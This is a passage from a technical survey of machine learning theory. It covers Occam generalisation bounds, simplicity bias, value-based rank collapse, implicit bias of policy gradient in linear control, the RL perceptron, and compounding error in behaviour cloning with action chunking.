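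Random guessing between two digits gives 50% accuracy, so in this experiment the architecture accounts for the rise to about 83% and gradient descent for the remaining 13 points. These shares could be very different for a large network on a large dataset, where guess and check would never finish. They also depend on the network's width and depth. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra width helped gradient descent but did little for guess and check, and extra depth hurt both.

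Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results of this kind for a simplified model that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several other tables together. As the model gets wider, guess and check eventually does no better than ignoring the measurements, but as it gets deeper, guess and check becomes perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth, though they caution that depth is not always harmful. Neither architecture nor gradient descent alone is enough for a general explanation.

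### The Occam bound

The argument from compressibility applies regardless of how training found the rule. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) bases it on a theorem that is decades old and short enough to derive here.

Suppose a rule gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of n independent training cases. If the rule was chosen before anyone saw the data, the chance that its average training score exceeds its expected score on new cases by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

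Training chooses its rule after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every rule at once. To arrange this, fix a language for describing rules in advance, such that no complete description is the beginning of another. A theorem about codes then ensures that the numbers 2⁻ᴷ, one for each rule with a K-bit description, add up to at most 1. If the total chance of failure is to be at most δ, one can therefore allow each rule a chance of δ × 2⁻ᴷ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives

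t = √[ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

With probability at least 1 − δ, no rule's training score exceeds its expected score by more than that rule's value of t, so the bound holds for whichever rule training selects. Rules with shorter descriptions have a smaller t because they were given a larger share of the failure probability δ.

With δ = 0.01 and a million training cases, the gap is at most about 0.06 for a rule that fits in 10,000 bits. If the rule needs 10 million bits, the formula gives 1.86, which guarantees nothing because scores can't differ by more than 1. Ten million bits is small for a modern network.

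In practice, K comes from the size of the compressed network on disk, with a small correction for marking where the file ends. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network with millions of parameters far enough to show, with at least 95% probability, that its error rate on new CIFAR-10 images was at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for guessing.

The same formula explains why networks that memorise random labels don't get a guarantee. A random label with ten possible values carries about 3.3 bits of information, so a network that reproduces n of them takes at least about 3.3n bits to describe. The bound is then about 1.07 for any n.

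For policies, the Occam bound is limited by the number of independent cases. An agent trained on 500 Procgen levels may see hundreds of millions of frames, but all the frames from one level share its layout. Only the levels are independent draws, so n is 500 however many time steps the agent trains for. A description of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, gives a bound of 0.27. Beyond roughly 1,436 bits, or 180 bytes, the bound exceeds 1, and a network that plays a video game is unlikely to fit in 180 bytes. PAC-Bayes bounds can need fewer bits because they cover a spread of similar networks instead of a single one. But for a policy trained on a few hundred levels, the basic Occam bound shows why simplicity could help and is far from proving that it did.

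The argument also does not explain why trained networks are compressible. According to Wilson, larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, and the reason is still an open question. Wilson suggests that extra parameters increase the share of parameter space occupied by solutions that tolerate small changes, which are also easier to compress. To support this, Wilson cites the guess-and-check results of Chiang and colleagues, as showing that the biases of gradient descent are unnecessary, but this support is weak given what Peleg and Hein had found a year earlier about the initialisation.

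### Whether simplicity is an explanation

Wilson argues more broadly that none of this requires a new theory of learning. A polynomial with terms up to the 150th power can behave like a large network if its training penalises higher powers more heavily. It passes through every point when the data is pure noise but fits a straight line when the points lie on one, so it memorises only when no simpler rule fits. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some rules that leaves the others available.

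Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this use of simplicity lacks the support it had in the classical theory. Classical theorems show that a *set* of rules with limited flexibility generalises reliably, and this holds for a small set even if each rule in it is very complicated. Explanations of deep learning instead appeal to the simplicity of the one rule that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that ties this to good generalisation. They also point out that how simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. Even counting parameters can mislead, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter but can separate any number of suitably placed points in any pattern.

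Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the Occam bound gives a tight guarantee only if the rules that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the problem. The derivation supports them because it works for any language fixed in advance, including one that gives a one-bit description to some absurd rule for steering a robot. The bound would be tight for that rule, but the rule would do badly in training. Ordinary languages are useful because short rules written in them often fit real data, and the theorem can't explain why they do.

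Wilson doesn't deny this, and appeals to evidence that real-world data tend to have short descriptions. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much remains to be explained under that assumption. Wilson is right that old mathematics is compatible with the success of large networks, though it doesn't predict that success on its own, as the critics point out. The assumption is easy to defend for a policy that plays a generated game, because all the levels come from one program with the same physics. This gives good reason to expect that a fairly short rule will work well on many of them. The assumption is harder to defend for a robot that has to work in any home.

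### Where simple rules are the wrong ones

If the true rule is complicated, a preference for simple rules should make a network generalise worse. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and it contributes much of the preference for simple rules. For each of more than 20 datasets, the researchers had a program search for the activation function that gave the best results on held-out data.

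For image classification, the search found little improvement, and when it started from ReLU, it ended near a smooth version of ReLU that is already popular. The new activation functions clearly helped when networks had to predict the digit in the same images as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, and the better networks computed more complex functions. On 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, ordinary networks often did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap. In such data, a small change in an input such as the day of the week can abruptly change the right answer. The standard preference for simple functions suits image classification, perhaps because researchers spent years adjusting their networks to that task.

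A preference for simple rules can also lead a network to rely on the wrong cue. A network trained to tell water birds from land birds may learn to look at the background, because water is easier to recognise than the shape of a beak. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) predicts when this will happen by treating training as a search for the shortest total description of the data. The total is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections to its predictions, which grows with the number of examples. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits plus 0.1 bits of corrections per example, while the rule based on the bird takes 1,100 bits and needs no corrections. The background rule gives the shorter total up to 10,000 examples, after which the rule based on the bird does.

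More data can also make the learned rule less robust. With enough examples, a network may benefit from learning complicated details that improve predictions only in the settings the training data came from. Marty and colleagues tested both cases with handwritten digits, using colour as an easy but unreliable cue and a set of small watermarks as a complicated one. The networks switched between cues as the theory predicted, so they learned the most robust rule only when the amount of data was neither too small nor too large.

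The effect of a preference for simplicity also depends on the kind of robustness. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted this preference in CLIP, a family of large models that match images with text. Models with a stronger preference did better on images from unfamiliar sources but worse on images altered specifically to fool them.

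### How value-based training oversimplifies

DQN and similar algorithms learn partly from their own earlier estimates, which is called bootstrapping, rather than from fixed answers as supervised networks do. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that bootstrapping can make a helpful preference for simplicity harmful.

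The last hidden layer of the Q-network describes each situation by a list of numbers called features. The effective rank measures how many independent directions those features use, by counting the fewest directions that account for 99% of the total of the features' singular values. When DQN learned Atari games from a fixed set of recorded play, the rank first settled and then fell, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. The network was treating situations that needed different values as if they were alike, and the policy's performance generally fell along with the rank.

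Several controls point to bootstrapping as the cause. The collapse still happened when the researchers used four times as much data, restarted the network from scratch before each round of fitting, or only evaluated a fixed policy. It disappeared when they trained the network on complete observed returns instead of its own estimates. In a small grid world where they could compute the correct Q-values, training the network directly on those values didn't cause a collapse.

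This probably happens because small simplifications accumulate. Each fit smooths out some differences between situations, and the smoothed values become part of the next target. If each fit preserved 90% of a fine distinction, only about 12% would remain after 20 rounds. Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this for two simplified models of a network. They also found that the collapse came earlier when the algorithm made more updates per step of play. DQN normally makes one update every four steps, so it is less prone to collapse than algorithms designed to learn more from limited data.

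Penalising the collapse improved Atari results for agents trained on recorded play. *DR3* (2021) likewise adds an explicit penalty to counteract the implicit bias of bootstrapped training. Neither penalty settles why networks in reinforcement learning so often lose their ability to keep learning, known as loss of plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats diverging Q-values as one cause, while *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as still unknown. The usual remedies are to constrain the parameters or periodically reset part of the network.

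### SimBa, a simpler network for control

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) changes the architecture instead. Its network has three main components. The first rescales each sensor reading using its running average and spread, so that readings with large values don't dominate. The second is a series of blocks that each add a correction to their input, which leaves a direct linear path through the network. The third rescales the internal signals before the output.

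The researchers measured the preference for simplicity by initialising small test networks at random and separating their outputs into slow and fast variations, like the low and high notes in a sound. SimBa's outputs varied more slowly than those of a standard network. On three tasks with a simulated humanoid, a standard network got worse as it grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters, while SimBa kept improving.

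Replacing the standard network with SimBa improved three algorithms on hard tasks that involve controlling a simulated humanoid or dog, where the maximum return is 1,000. The average return rose by 570 points for soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control, and by 480 and 170 points for the other two. Across 51 control tasks in three collections, SAC with SimBa matched or beat most leading methods with less computation. The exception was TD-MPC2, which did better on one collection of humanoid tasks but used 2.5 times as much computation.

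SAC has two kinds of network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates Q-values. Enlarging the critic generally helped, while enlarging the actor tended to hurt. SimBa's main benefit may therefore be more reliable value estimates rather than a simpler policy. SimBa also kept improving when the researchers raised updates per step from 2 to 16, even without resets, whereas a competing design learned nothing useful without them.

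Architectures with higher simplicity scores earned higher returns, but it is less certain that simplicity is the reason. The scores came from untrained networks with only two inputs, and the components that raise them also keep the size of the signals under control. Lee and colleagues call the rescaling of sensor readings a key factor. Teney and colleagues found that a weaker preference for simplicity helped networks predict numbers, which is also what a critic does, so the benefit may well come from stability. On the 51 control tasks, the researchers scored the agents on the same tasks they were learning, so the gains are evidence of faster and more reliable learning, but not of better behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

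## What policy gradient training does in states it never started from

A robot trained from only one starting square may later have to start from another. How well it performs from there depends partly on which states it visited during training. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) analysed this for the linear quadratic regulator, a control problem in which policy gradient provably finds the best controller if the starting states cover every direction. They studied what policy gradient learns when the starting states leave some directions out.

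### Infinitely many perfect controllers

The state x is a list of D numbers, and at each step it changes to

x′ = Ax + Bu.

The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, u is the control, and B describes how the control acts on the state x. A linear controller sets u = Kx, so the next state is (A + BK)x. The cost is the squared length of the state, summed over an episode of H steps. The cost does not depend on u, and the control can push the state in any direction, so the best controller brings every state to zero in one step.

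Training from only a few starting states constrains the controller only at those states and their linear combinations. In two dimensions, training from e₁ = (1, 0) determines the first column of K, but the second column, which sets the control at e₂ = (0, 1), can contain any numbers. All of these controllers have the same minimal training cost, so only the implicit bias of training determines which one it produces.

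To measure extrapolation, the researchers take unit-length states at right angles to all the training starts and average ‖(A + BK)x‖², the squared length of the state one step later. They divide this average by the same average for a controller that is perfect from the training starts but applies no control at the other states. A ratio of 0 means perfect extrapolation, and 1 means that training did not improve control at the unseen states. A second measure compares the extra cost over the whole episode.

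### A two-dimensional example

Let B and the cost matrix both be the identity, let K start at zero, and train from e₁ only, with two time steps.

Suppose first that the state stays the same without control. If the controlled system multiplies e₁ by m₁ at each step, the cost is 1 + m₁² + m₁⁴, and training brings m₁ to zero. The control at e₂ has no effect on this cost, so its gradient is zero, training never changes it, and the error at e₂ stays at 1.

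Now suppose that the system swaps e₁ and e₂. With control, it sends e₁ to m₁e₂ and e₂ to m₂e₁, where m₁ = m₂ = 1 before training. (The other two entries of the matrix start at zero and have zero gradient, so they stay there.) Starting from e₁, the state is m₁e₂ after one step and m₁m₂e₁ after two. Leaving out the constant cost of the starting state, the cost is

C = m₁² + m₁²m₂².

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the two coefficients at the rates

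dm₁/dt = −2m₁(1 + m₂²) and dm₂/dt = −2m₁²m₂.

Dividing one equation by the other removes the time:

m₁ dm₁ = (1/m₂ + m₂) dm₂.

Integrating both sides and multiplying by 2 gives

m₁² = m₂² + ln(m₂²) + c,

and the starting values make c = 0. The first rate equation drives m₁ to zero, so at the end of training m₂² + ln(m₂²) = 0. The solution is m₂² ≈ 0.567. The error at e₂ is m₂², which started at 1, so it has fallen by 43% although no episode started there.

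The error does not fall to zero because the state reaches e₂ only while the controller still makes mistakes at e₁. As m₁ shrinks, visits to e₂ contribute less to the cost, and m₂ stops changing. The remaining error also depends on the step size. A single gradient step of size 1/4 takes m₁ to 0 and m₂ to 1/2, which leaves an error of 0.25 instead of 0.567.

This differs from the implicit bias in linear regression, where gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Here, the smallest perfect controller applies no control at e₂ and has a sum of 1, but gradient flow ends at a controller with a sum of about 1.06. A controller's training inputs include the states it moves through, so they change during training, unlike the fixed inputs in regression.

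### From no extrapolation to perfect extrapolation

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. If a state is at right angles to every state the system visited during training, the learned controller applies zero control there. Policy gradient therefore doesn't extrapolate at all on systems that never move outside the directions spanned by their starting states, such as the one that leaves every state in place.

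At the other extreme is a system that moves e₁ to e₂, e₂ to e₃ and so on, and finally back to e₁. Training from e₁ alone, with a suitable step size, reduces the error ratio to at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

when H is a multiple of D. In two dimensions, this is 0.25 for two steps and 0.01 for 18, and it approaches zero as the horizon grows. Extrapolation can also be perfect with a short horizon if the cost counts only the first coordinate. In the example above, the cost to be reduced would then be m₁²m₂². The two coefficients matter equally, so training shrinks them together and both go to zero.

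Most systems fall between these two extremes. To study a typical case, the researchers filled A with random numbers and proved that the first gradient step reduces the average error at unseen states. The guaranteed reduction is tiny, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for five dimensions and five time steps at the largest step size the formula allows. Evidence for the actual size of the effect comes from experiments. In 20 runs with systems of this size, policy gradient extrapolated substantially on both the cycling system and the random ones. It usually extrapolated less on the random ones, and the theory doesn't explain why. Lengthening the horizon from five steps to eight helped, as predicted, but training became unreliable at much longer horizons.

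Control is usually penalised, and adding a penalty can remove the ambiguity. If control and distance from zero are penalised equally and the horizon is infinite, the best controller for the cycling system cancels only about 62% of the movement at each step. The state then passes through every direction on its way to zero, so training from e₁ alone has a single best solution, which is optimal from every starting state. The ambiguity remains in the system that leaves states in place.

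### Pendulums and quadcopters

The same researchers tested small neural controllers, four layers deep and 50 units wide, on two simulated non-linear systems. The first task was to balance a pendulum upright. In training, the pendulum started from only two positions, about 29 degrees to either side of upright. The five test positions included hanging straight down, and the controller finished within 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) of upright from all of them.

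A controller can balance the pendulum from the training positions and still fail from others. The researchers showed this by training another network to do well from the two training positions and badly elsewhere. It matched the ordinarily trained network from the training positions, but left the pendulum hanging down from all five test positions. Ordinary policy gradient training neither rewarded nor penalised performance from the unseen positions, yet it found a controller that worked from them.

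The likely reason is that an untrained network produces almost no force, so the pendulum falls in the early episodes and passes through the lower positions. Training then has to improve the policy's performance in those positions, even though no episode started there. Untrained networks can also move an agent themselves. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) showed in a toy model that their successive actions are correlated, which can carry an agent steadily in one direction or make it drift at random.

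The second task was to bring a quadcopter to a hover at a height of 1 metre within one second. Training started at heights between 0.75 and 1.25 metres, and the five test flights started at 0.5 metres. Three flights ended within 4 centimetres of the target height and a fourth reached 0.88 metres, but the fifth was back at 0.5 metres and falling at 3.2 metres per second. These results are more mixed than Razin and colleagues suggest when they describe the extrapolation as near-perfect. In another experiment they added five test flights starting at 0.25 metres, and all five ended still moving downwards, at between 1.4 and 3.1 metres per second. The controller did much better than the deliberately bad one in both experiments, but its advantage shrank with distance from the training states.

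Another test started the quadcopter at different horizontal distances from the target, some more than twice as far as in training. It got close to the target every time, though often tilted or still moving fast. An uncontrolled quadcopter falls but doesn't drift sideways, so visits to distant states early in training don't obviously explain this result. The network's bias toward simple rules may have helped, since a rule that corrects a small sideways error can also correct a larger one, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

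### The RL perceptron

The linear model explains which states training reaches, but it uses exact gradients, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning from rare rewards. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses that difficulty in a model simple enough to solve. The policy is a single layer of weights that turns each observation into a choice between left and right. A second, fixed set of weights, called the teacher, defines the correct choice. Each episode consists of T choices. If the policy gets enough of them right, it receives a reward, and the update makes every choice in the episode more likely.

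Every observation is a fresh random draw, so the policy's accuracy measures in-distribution generalisation. It depends only on the angle θ between the policy's weights and the teacher's:

P = 1 − θ/π.

Random weights are nearly at right angles to the teacher's when there are many inputs, so P starts at about 1/2. As the number of inputs grows, random fluctuations average out, and the whole course of learning can be described by two equations, one for the length of the policy's weight vector and one for its overlap with the teacher's. Simulations with 900 inputs closely matched the equations.

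If the reward requires all T choices to be right, the overlap grows at a rate proportional to

(1 + cos θ) Pᵀ⁻¹.

For T = 12, an untrained policy earns a reward in only one episode in 4,096, while a policy with 90% accuracy earns one in 28% of episodes, so performance barely improves for a long time and then rises rapidly. The first reward is as rare as in the worst-case tree with two actions and 12 steps, but here the same weights determine all 12 choices. A rewarded episode therefore improves the policy on every future observation, rather than only revealing one correct sequence, as it would in the tree.

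Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, found that the delay grows even more steeply in a model of an agent aiming at a target. They measured the initial error in the agent's aim in widths, which combine the target's size with the random spread of the agent's actions. Starting six widths away instead of four multiplies the training time by roughly 9,000. If the reward is informative at every distance, the time grows only with the logarithm of the distance. The delay is also much shorter when the correct aim depends on what the agent observes, because the weights on those observations first move away from their correct values, which spreads the agent's shots more widely and makes hits more common.

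Penalising failed episodes gives the policy something to learn from immediately. In the RL perceptron, this speeds up early learning but can also trap the policy at low accuracy. With eight choices per episode, a reward of 1 and no penalty, the policy eventually matches the teacher. With a penalty of 0.045, whether it does so depends on the starting weights, and with 0.05 it never does. Vastola and colleagues describe a similar trap when effort is penalised, in which the agent stops pursuing the target and does almost nothing.

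### Easy rewards and final accuracy

Patel and colleagues also predict a trade-off between speed and accuracy. With 13 choices per episode, requiring fewer correct choices for a reward speeds up early learning but lowers the policy's final accuracy. A lenient reward is easier to earn, but it also reinforces the wrong choices in a successful episode.

One test of the theory used a modified version of Bossfight, one of the Procgen games. The agent could only move left or right, and it won by surviving 100 time steps of enemy fire. A single-layer network learned directly from 6,720 pixel values. Agents that had four lives in training improved faster at first, but agents trained with one life eventually overtook them when both were tested with one life. The one-life agents also put more weight on the parts of the screen that matter for dodging projectiles. These results match the theory well,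 though the network was almost as simple as the one in the model.

For Pong, the researchers used a deep network and gave a reward only if the agent kept the ball in play for 30, 50, 70 or 90 time steps. Longer requirements slowed learning, as predicted. Agents trained on 50 or 70 steps later survived significantly longer than those trained on 30, but the difference between 50 and 70 was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.079). The 90-step agents had not caught up when training stopped, which was before any group reached its final accuracy. Longer episodes also expose the agent to more of the game, so the Pong results support the prediction about speed better than the one about accuracy.

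### Reaching the target before finding the best path

Solvable models can also show why a policy may become useful long before it is optimal. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) studies an agent that plans a whole sequence of movements to intercept a target. In the simplest version, the agent is penalised for effort, with weight a, and for missing the target at the end, with weight g. Errors in the final position shrink at a rate proportional to a + g, while errors in how the agent distributes its movement over time shrink at a rate proportional to a.

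Every movement changes the final position, so all the movements receive the same correction and their effects add up. Shifting effort from one moment to another leaves the final position unchanged, so only the effort cost corrects how effort is spread over time. If g is 99 times a, the agent learns where to finish 100 times faster than it learns the most efficient way to get there. A training run that stops early can therefore produce a policy that reliably reaches the target by a wasteful route.

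### From toy models to large networks

These models predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. The linear model includes movement between states but no sampling noise. The RL perceptron learns from sampled rewards, but its choices don't affect what it observes next. Real policies face sampling noise and movement between states at once. The neural controllers for the pendulum and quadcopter had fewer than 10,000 parameters and were trained with gradients calculated through a known simulator, which PPO does not have.

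The result that unvisited states receive no control also fails for large networks. A linear controller can change its behaviour in one direction without affecting a direction at right angles to it. A network's shared parameters prevent this separation, so training in some states can improve or damage its behaviour in states it has never visited. A pretrained network also doesn't start from zero, and may already behave sensibly in many unvisited states.

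The idea that early mistakes extend training to new states is still plausible for large networks, because it requires only that actions affect later states and that training uses the whole episode. But Razin and colleagues note that learned controllers often extrapolate poorly in practice, and they suggest choosing starting states from which the system explores more. For linear systems, a developer can check whether the visited states cover every direction. No comparable measure exists yet for the non-linear systems they tested, as the quadcopter's sideways flights show.

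## Why small errors need not ruin a long task

In policy gradient training, a policy's early mistakes take it into new states, and training then improves its behaviour there. Behaviour cloning trains the network only on states that an expert visited. Its first mistake in use can therefore take it into a state that the demonstrations don't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. This problem, called *compounding error*, is the classical reason to expect imitation to fail at long tasks.

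### The quadratic bound

A short version of the argument comes from Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps, each step is worth up to 1 point, and the first mistake forfeits every point from then on. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs H − t + 1 points. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected shortfall of no more than

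min(H, εH²).

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the learner can lose at most 10 of the expert's 100 points under the bound. The exact sum is about 4.9, because the first mistake comes, on average, near the middle of the episode, when the learner has already earned half the points. For 1,000 steps, the bound rises to all 1,000 points, and the exact sum is 368. Making the task ten times longer raises the share lost from 5% to 37%.

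The argument is pessimistic because it treats every mistake as fatal. A robot that drives into a dead end can usually turn round.

### Recoverability and DAgger

*Recoverability* is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write it as

μ = max [ Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a) ],

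where Q is the expert's Q-function and the maximum is over all states, actions and time steps. In the 25-square maze, μ is 2 as long as there are moves to spare, since a wrong move costs one step out and one step back. In the mountain race, μ is the whole reward, because no expert can rescue a runner from the chasm.

The learner's total shortfall is the sum of the points each of its actions would lose if the expert took over immediately afterwards. With an error rate of ε, the learner makes εH mistakes per episode on average, so it loses at most μεH points on average. If μ = 1, the learner loses at most 0.1 points over the same 100 steps at the same error rate of 0.001, a hundredth of what the quadratic bound allows.

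But here ε has to be the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. A cloned policy may be wrong once in a thousand steps on the expert's route and far more often elsewhere, and the demonstrations can't show this. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) collects the missing data from the states the learner reaches.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
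3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

According to *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019), letting the learner question the expert as it goes makes the shortfall grow with the horizon, H, rather than with H². The extra questions can be a heavy burden, since many experts are people. The improvement also depends on mistakes being recoverable. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, for policies stored as tables, there are environments where every learner's shortfall grows with H², even if it can question the expert. In a state it has never visited, such a learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads.

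### Counting episodes instead of steps

Foster and colleagues showed that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed training with the *logarithmic loss*, which adds up log(1/p) over all the demonstrated actions, where p is the probability the policy gave to the action the expert took. Language models learn to predict text with the same objective. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's shortfall is at most

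8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. The horizon, H, doesn't appear. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R equals H, so the shortfall grows in proportion to H, but the share of the reward lost stays the same.

The result has three main assumptions: the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, some setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly, and the same network serves all time steps. The third is needed because ln|Π| would grow with H if each step had a separate network.

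The proof compares the learner and the expert over a whole episode, with the same starting state and the same random draws. They pass through the same states until they first choose different actions. If they never do, they earn the same return; otherwise, the learner earns at most R less than the expert. The learner's expected shortfall is therefore at most R times the probability that they choose different actions at any point in the episode.

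The probability that the learner and the expert disagree at any point in an episode is the same whichever of them is in control, because both visit the same states up to the first disagreement. The expert's demonstrations are therefore enough to estimate it, and the argument doesn't need to consider how the learner behaves in unfamiliar states. Minimising the logarithmic loss finds the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. Standard results about maximum likelihood estimates then show that the probability of any disagreement shrinks in proportion to ln|Π|/n, however long the episodes are.

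The earlier arithmetic still holds, so a policy that errs on one step in a thousand loses about 5 points out of 100 on average if its mistakes are fatal. But longer demonstrations make it easier to rule out such a policy. If its mistakes are spread evenly, its actions differ from the demonstrated ones at least once in about 10% of demonstrations that last 100 steps and 63% of those that last 1,000. The older analysis did not account for this because it bounded the error of an average step and then multiplied by H.

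The bound is too loose to estimate how many demonstrations a real network needs. If describing a policy takes 1,000 bits and δ is 0.01, the bound requires about 56,000 demonstrations to guarantee a shortfall below a tenth of R. But it does show why the number of demonstrations need not increase with the length of the task.

Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, including DAgger, can improve on this scaling in general when the policy uses the same network at every time step, even if μ = 1. The quadratic growth that Rajaraman and colleagues found applies when the policy instead has separate entries for each time step. In that case, DAgger can help if mistakes are recoverable.

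The guarantee weakens if its assumptions fail. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with H² when every step earns a reward. The factor H can return if no setting of the network matches the expert and we know only that the best setting has a small average error per step. DAgger can also help when a mistake is easier to correct than to avoid. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task where the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but any first move is easy to correct. DAgger solves it in a few episodes by learning the correction, whereas behaviour cloning has to learn the first move.

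### Walkers, spaceships and brackets

To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in two environments. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure must walk to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game, a spaceship shoots enemies. The experts were networks trained with PPO. The imitators started from new random weights but had the same architecture, so they could in principle match the experts exactly. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was the same at every horizon.

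In Walker2d, the imitator's shortfall was about the same at every horizon. In BeamRider, it fell slightly as the horizon grew, probably because longer demonstrations contain more examples. These conditions favoured the imitator, since walking for 500 steps takes no more skill than walking for 50, and the experts were networks of the same design as their imitators, which real experts rarely are.

In a third test, closer to language, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) had to complete a string of brackets so that each one closed in the right order. Here the shortfall did grow with the length of the string. The researchers attribute this to the rule becoming harder to represent, and in support they found that the expert network's weights also grew with length. A longer task can therefore need more demonstrations because it demands more skill, even if errors don't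 compound.

Language models meet some of the theorem's conditions, because one network produces every token and training uses the logarithmic loss. But the people who wrote the training text don't always continue a sentence the same way, and no network exactly reproduces how they write. The bracket test is also too small to show how errors add up when a language-model agent works for hours.

### When errors grow exponentially

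The whole-episode argument works only if the learner matches the expert's actions exactly. If a motor accepts any force within a range, a learned policy will almost never choose exactly the expert's force. The two then disagree in practically every episode, so the bound guarantees nothing.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially with the horizon. For a one-dimensional example, let d be the distance from the expert's path, and suppose that the system on its own shrinks d to 0.8d at each step. The expert also subtracts 0.3d, which leaves 0.5d. The demonstrations all stay on the path, where d = 0, so they contain no information about this correction. A learner that *adds* 0.4d instead fits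 them perfectly, but it multiplies every deviation by 1.2 at each step, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 9 after 50 steps.

This is a worst case. Walker2d has continuous actions too, and its errors did not compound in the tests by Foster and colleagues.

### How action chunking stops the growth

A policy with *action chunking* predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before it makes another observation. Robot developers adopted the method because it worked, and Zhang and colleagues propose that stability explains why.

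In the example, suppose the learner sees a deviation of 1 and wrongly expects its corrections to halve the deviation at every step. It plans to add 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, halving the correction each time. If it follows this plan without looking again, the deviation goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.16, 1.03 and 0.87, and reaches 0.25 after ten steps. If it looks again after every step, it applies the full wrong correction each time, and the deviation grows by 20% per step. If it commits to four or more actions between looks, the deviation shrinks, because the planned corrections fade and the system is stable on its own.

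Zhang and colleagues prove a general version under three conditions. Deviations must shrink when the system is left alone, the policies' actions can't change too abruptly with the state, and the learned policy must be stable in the model of the world that its plans imply, even if that model is wrong. A fairly short chunk is then enough to keep the total squared error within a constant factor of the imitation error on the expert's states, however long the task is.

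Many robot arms come close to meeting the first condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy commands. Zhang and colleagues tested such an arm on a simulated tool-hanging task, using 100 demonstrations from a trained network. The success rate rose sharply when the arm carried out slightly longer chunks of actions, but not when the policy predicted long chunks and the arm used only the first action of each. Chunking made performance much worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks such a controller.

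### Adding noise to the demonstrations

If the system magnifies deviations, the results of Simchowitz and colleagues imply that, in the worst case, no learning method can keep them from growing exponentially using only ordinary demonstrations, so the data have to change. In some demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off the path, and the recorded actions show how the expert brings it back. In the one-dimensional example, the data would then contain the correction of −0.3d, so the learner could no longer fit them by adding 0.4d.

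The noise needs no special design because it enters the system through the same motors as the policy's own errors, so it produces the most data in the directions where those errors grow fastest. The expert's clean demonstrations still matter, because noise shifts the average route in a non-linear system. If the data is an even mixture of noisy and clean demonstrations, and the system and policy are smooth, the error bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

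In HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger, even though the researchers collected all the data before training any policy. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was disastrous at high noise levels.

### What robot tests found in 2026

The theory of chunking assumes that deviations shrink on their own. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At thousands of states in each task, Goyal changed one action by about as much as a trained policy errs, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the deviation for 24 steps. The deviation clearly shrank by half or more in at most 5.5% of states in any task, and clearly doubled in 3% to 31%. In most states it did neither. At the median growth rates, a deviation ended 15% to 87% larger.

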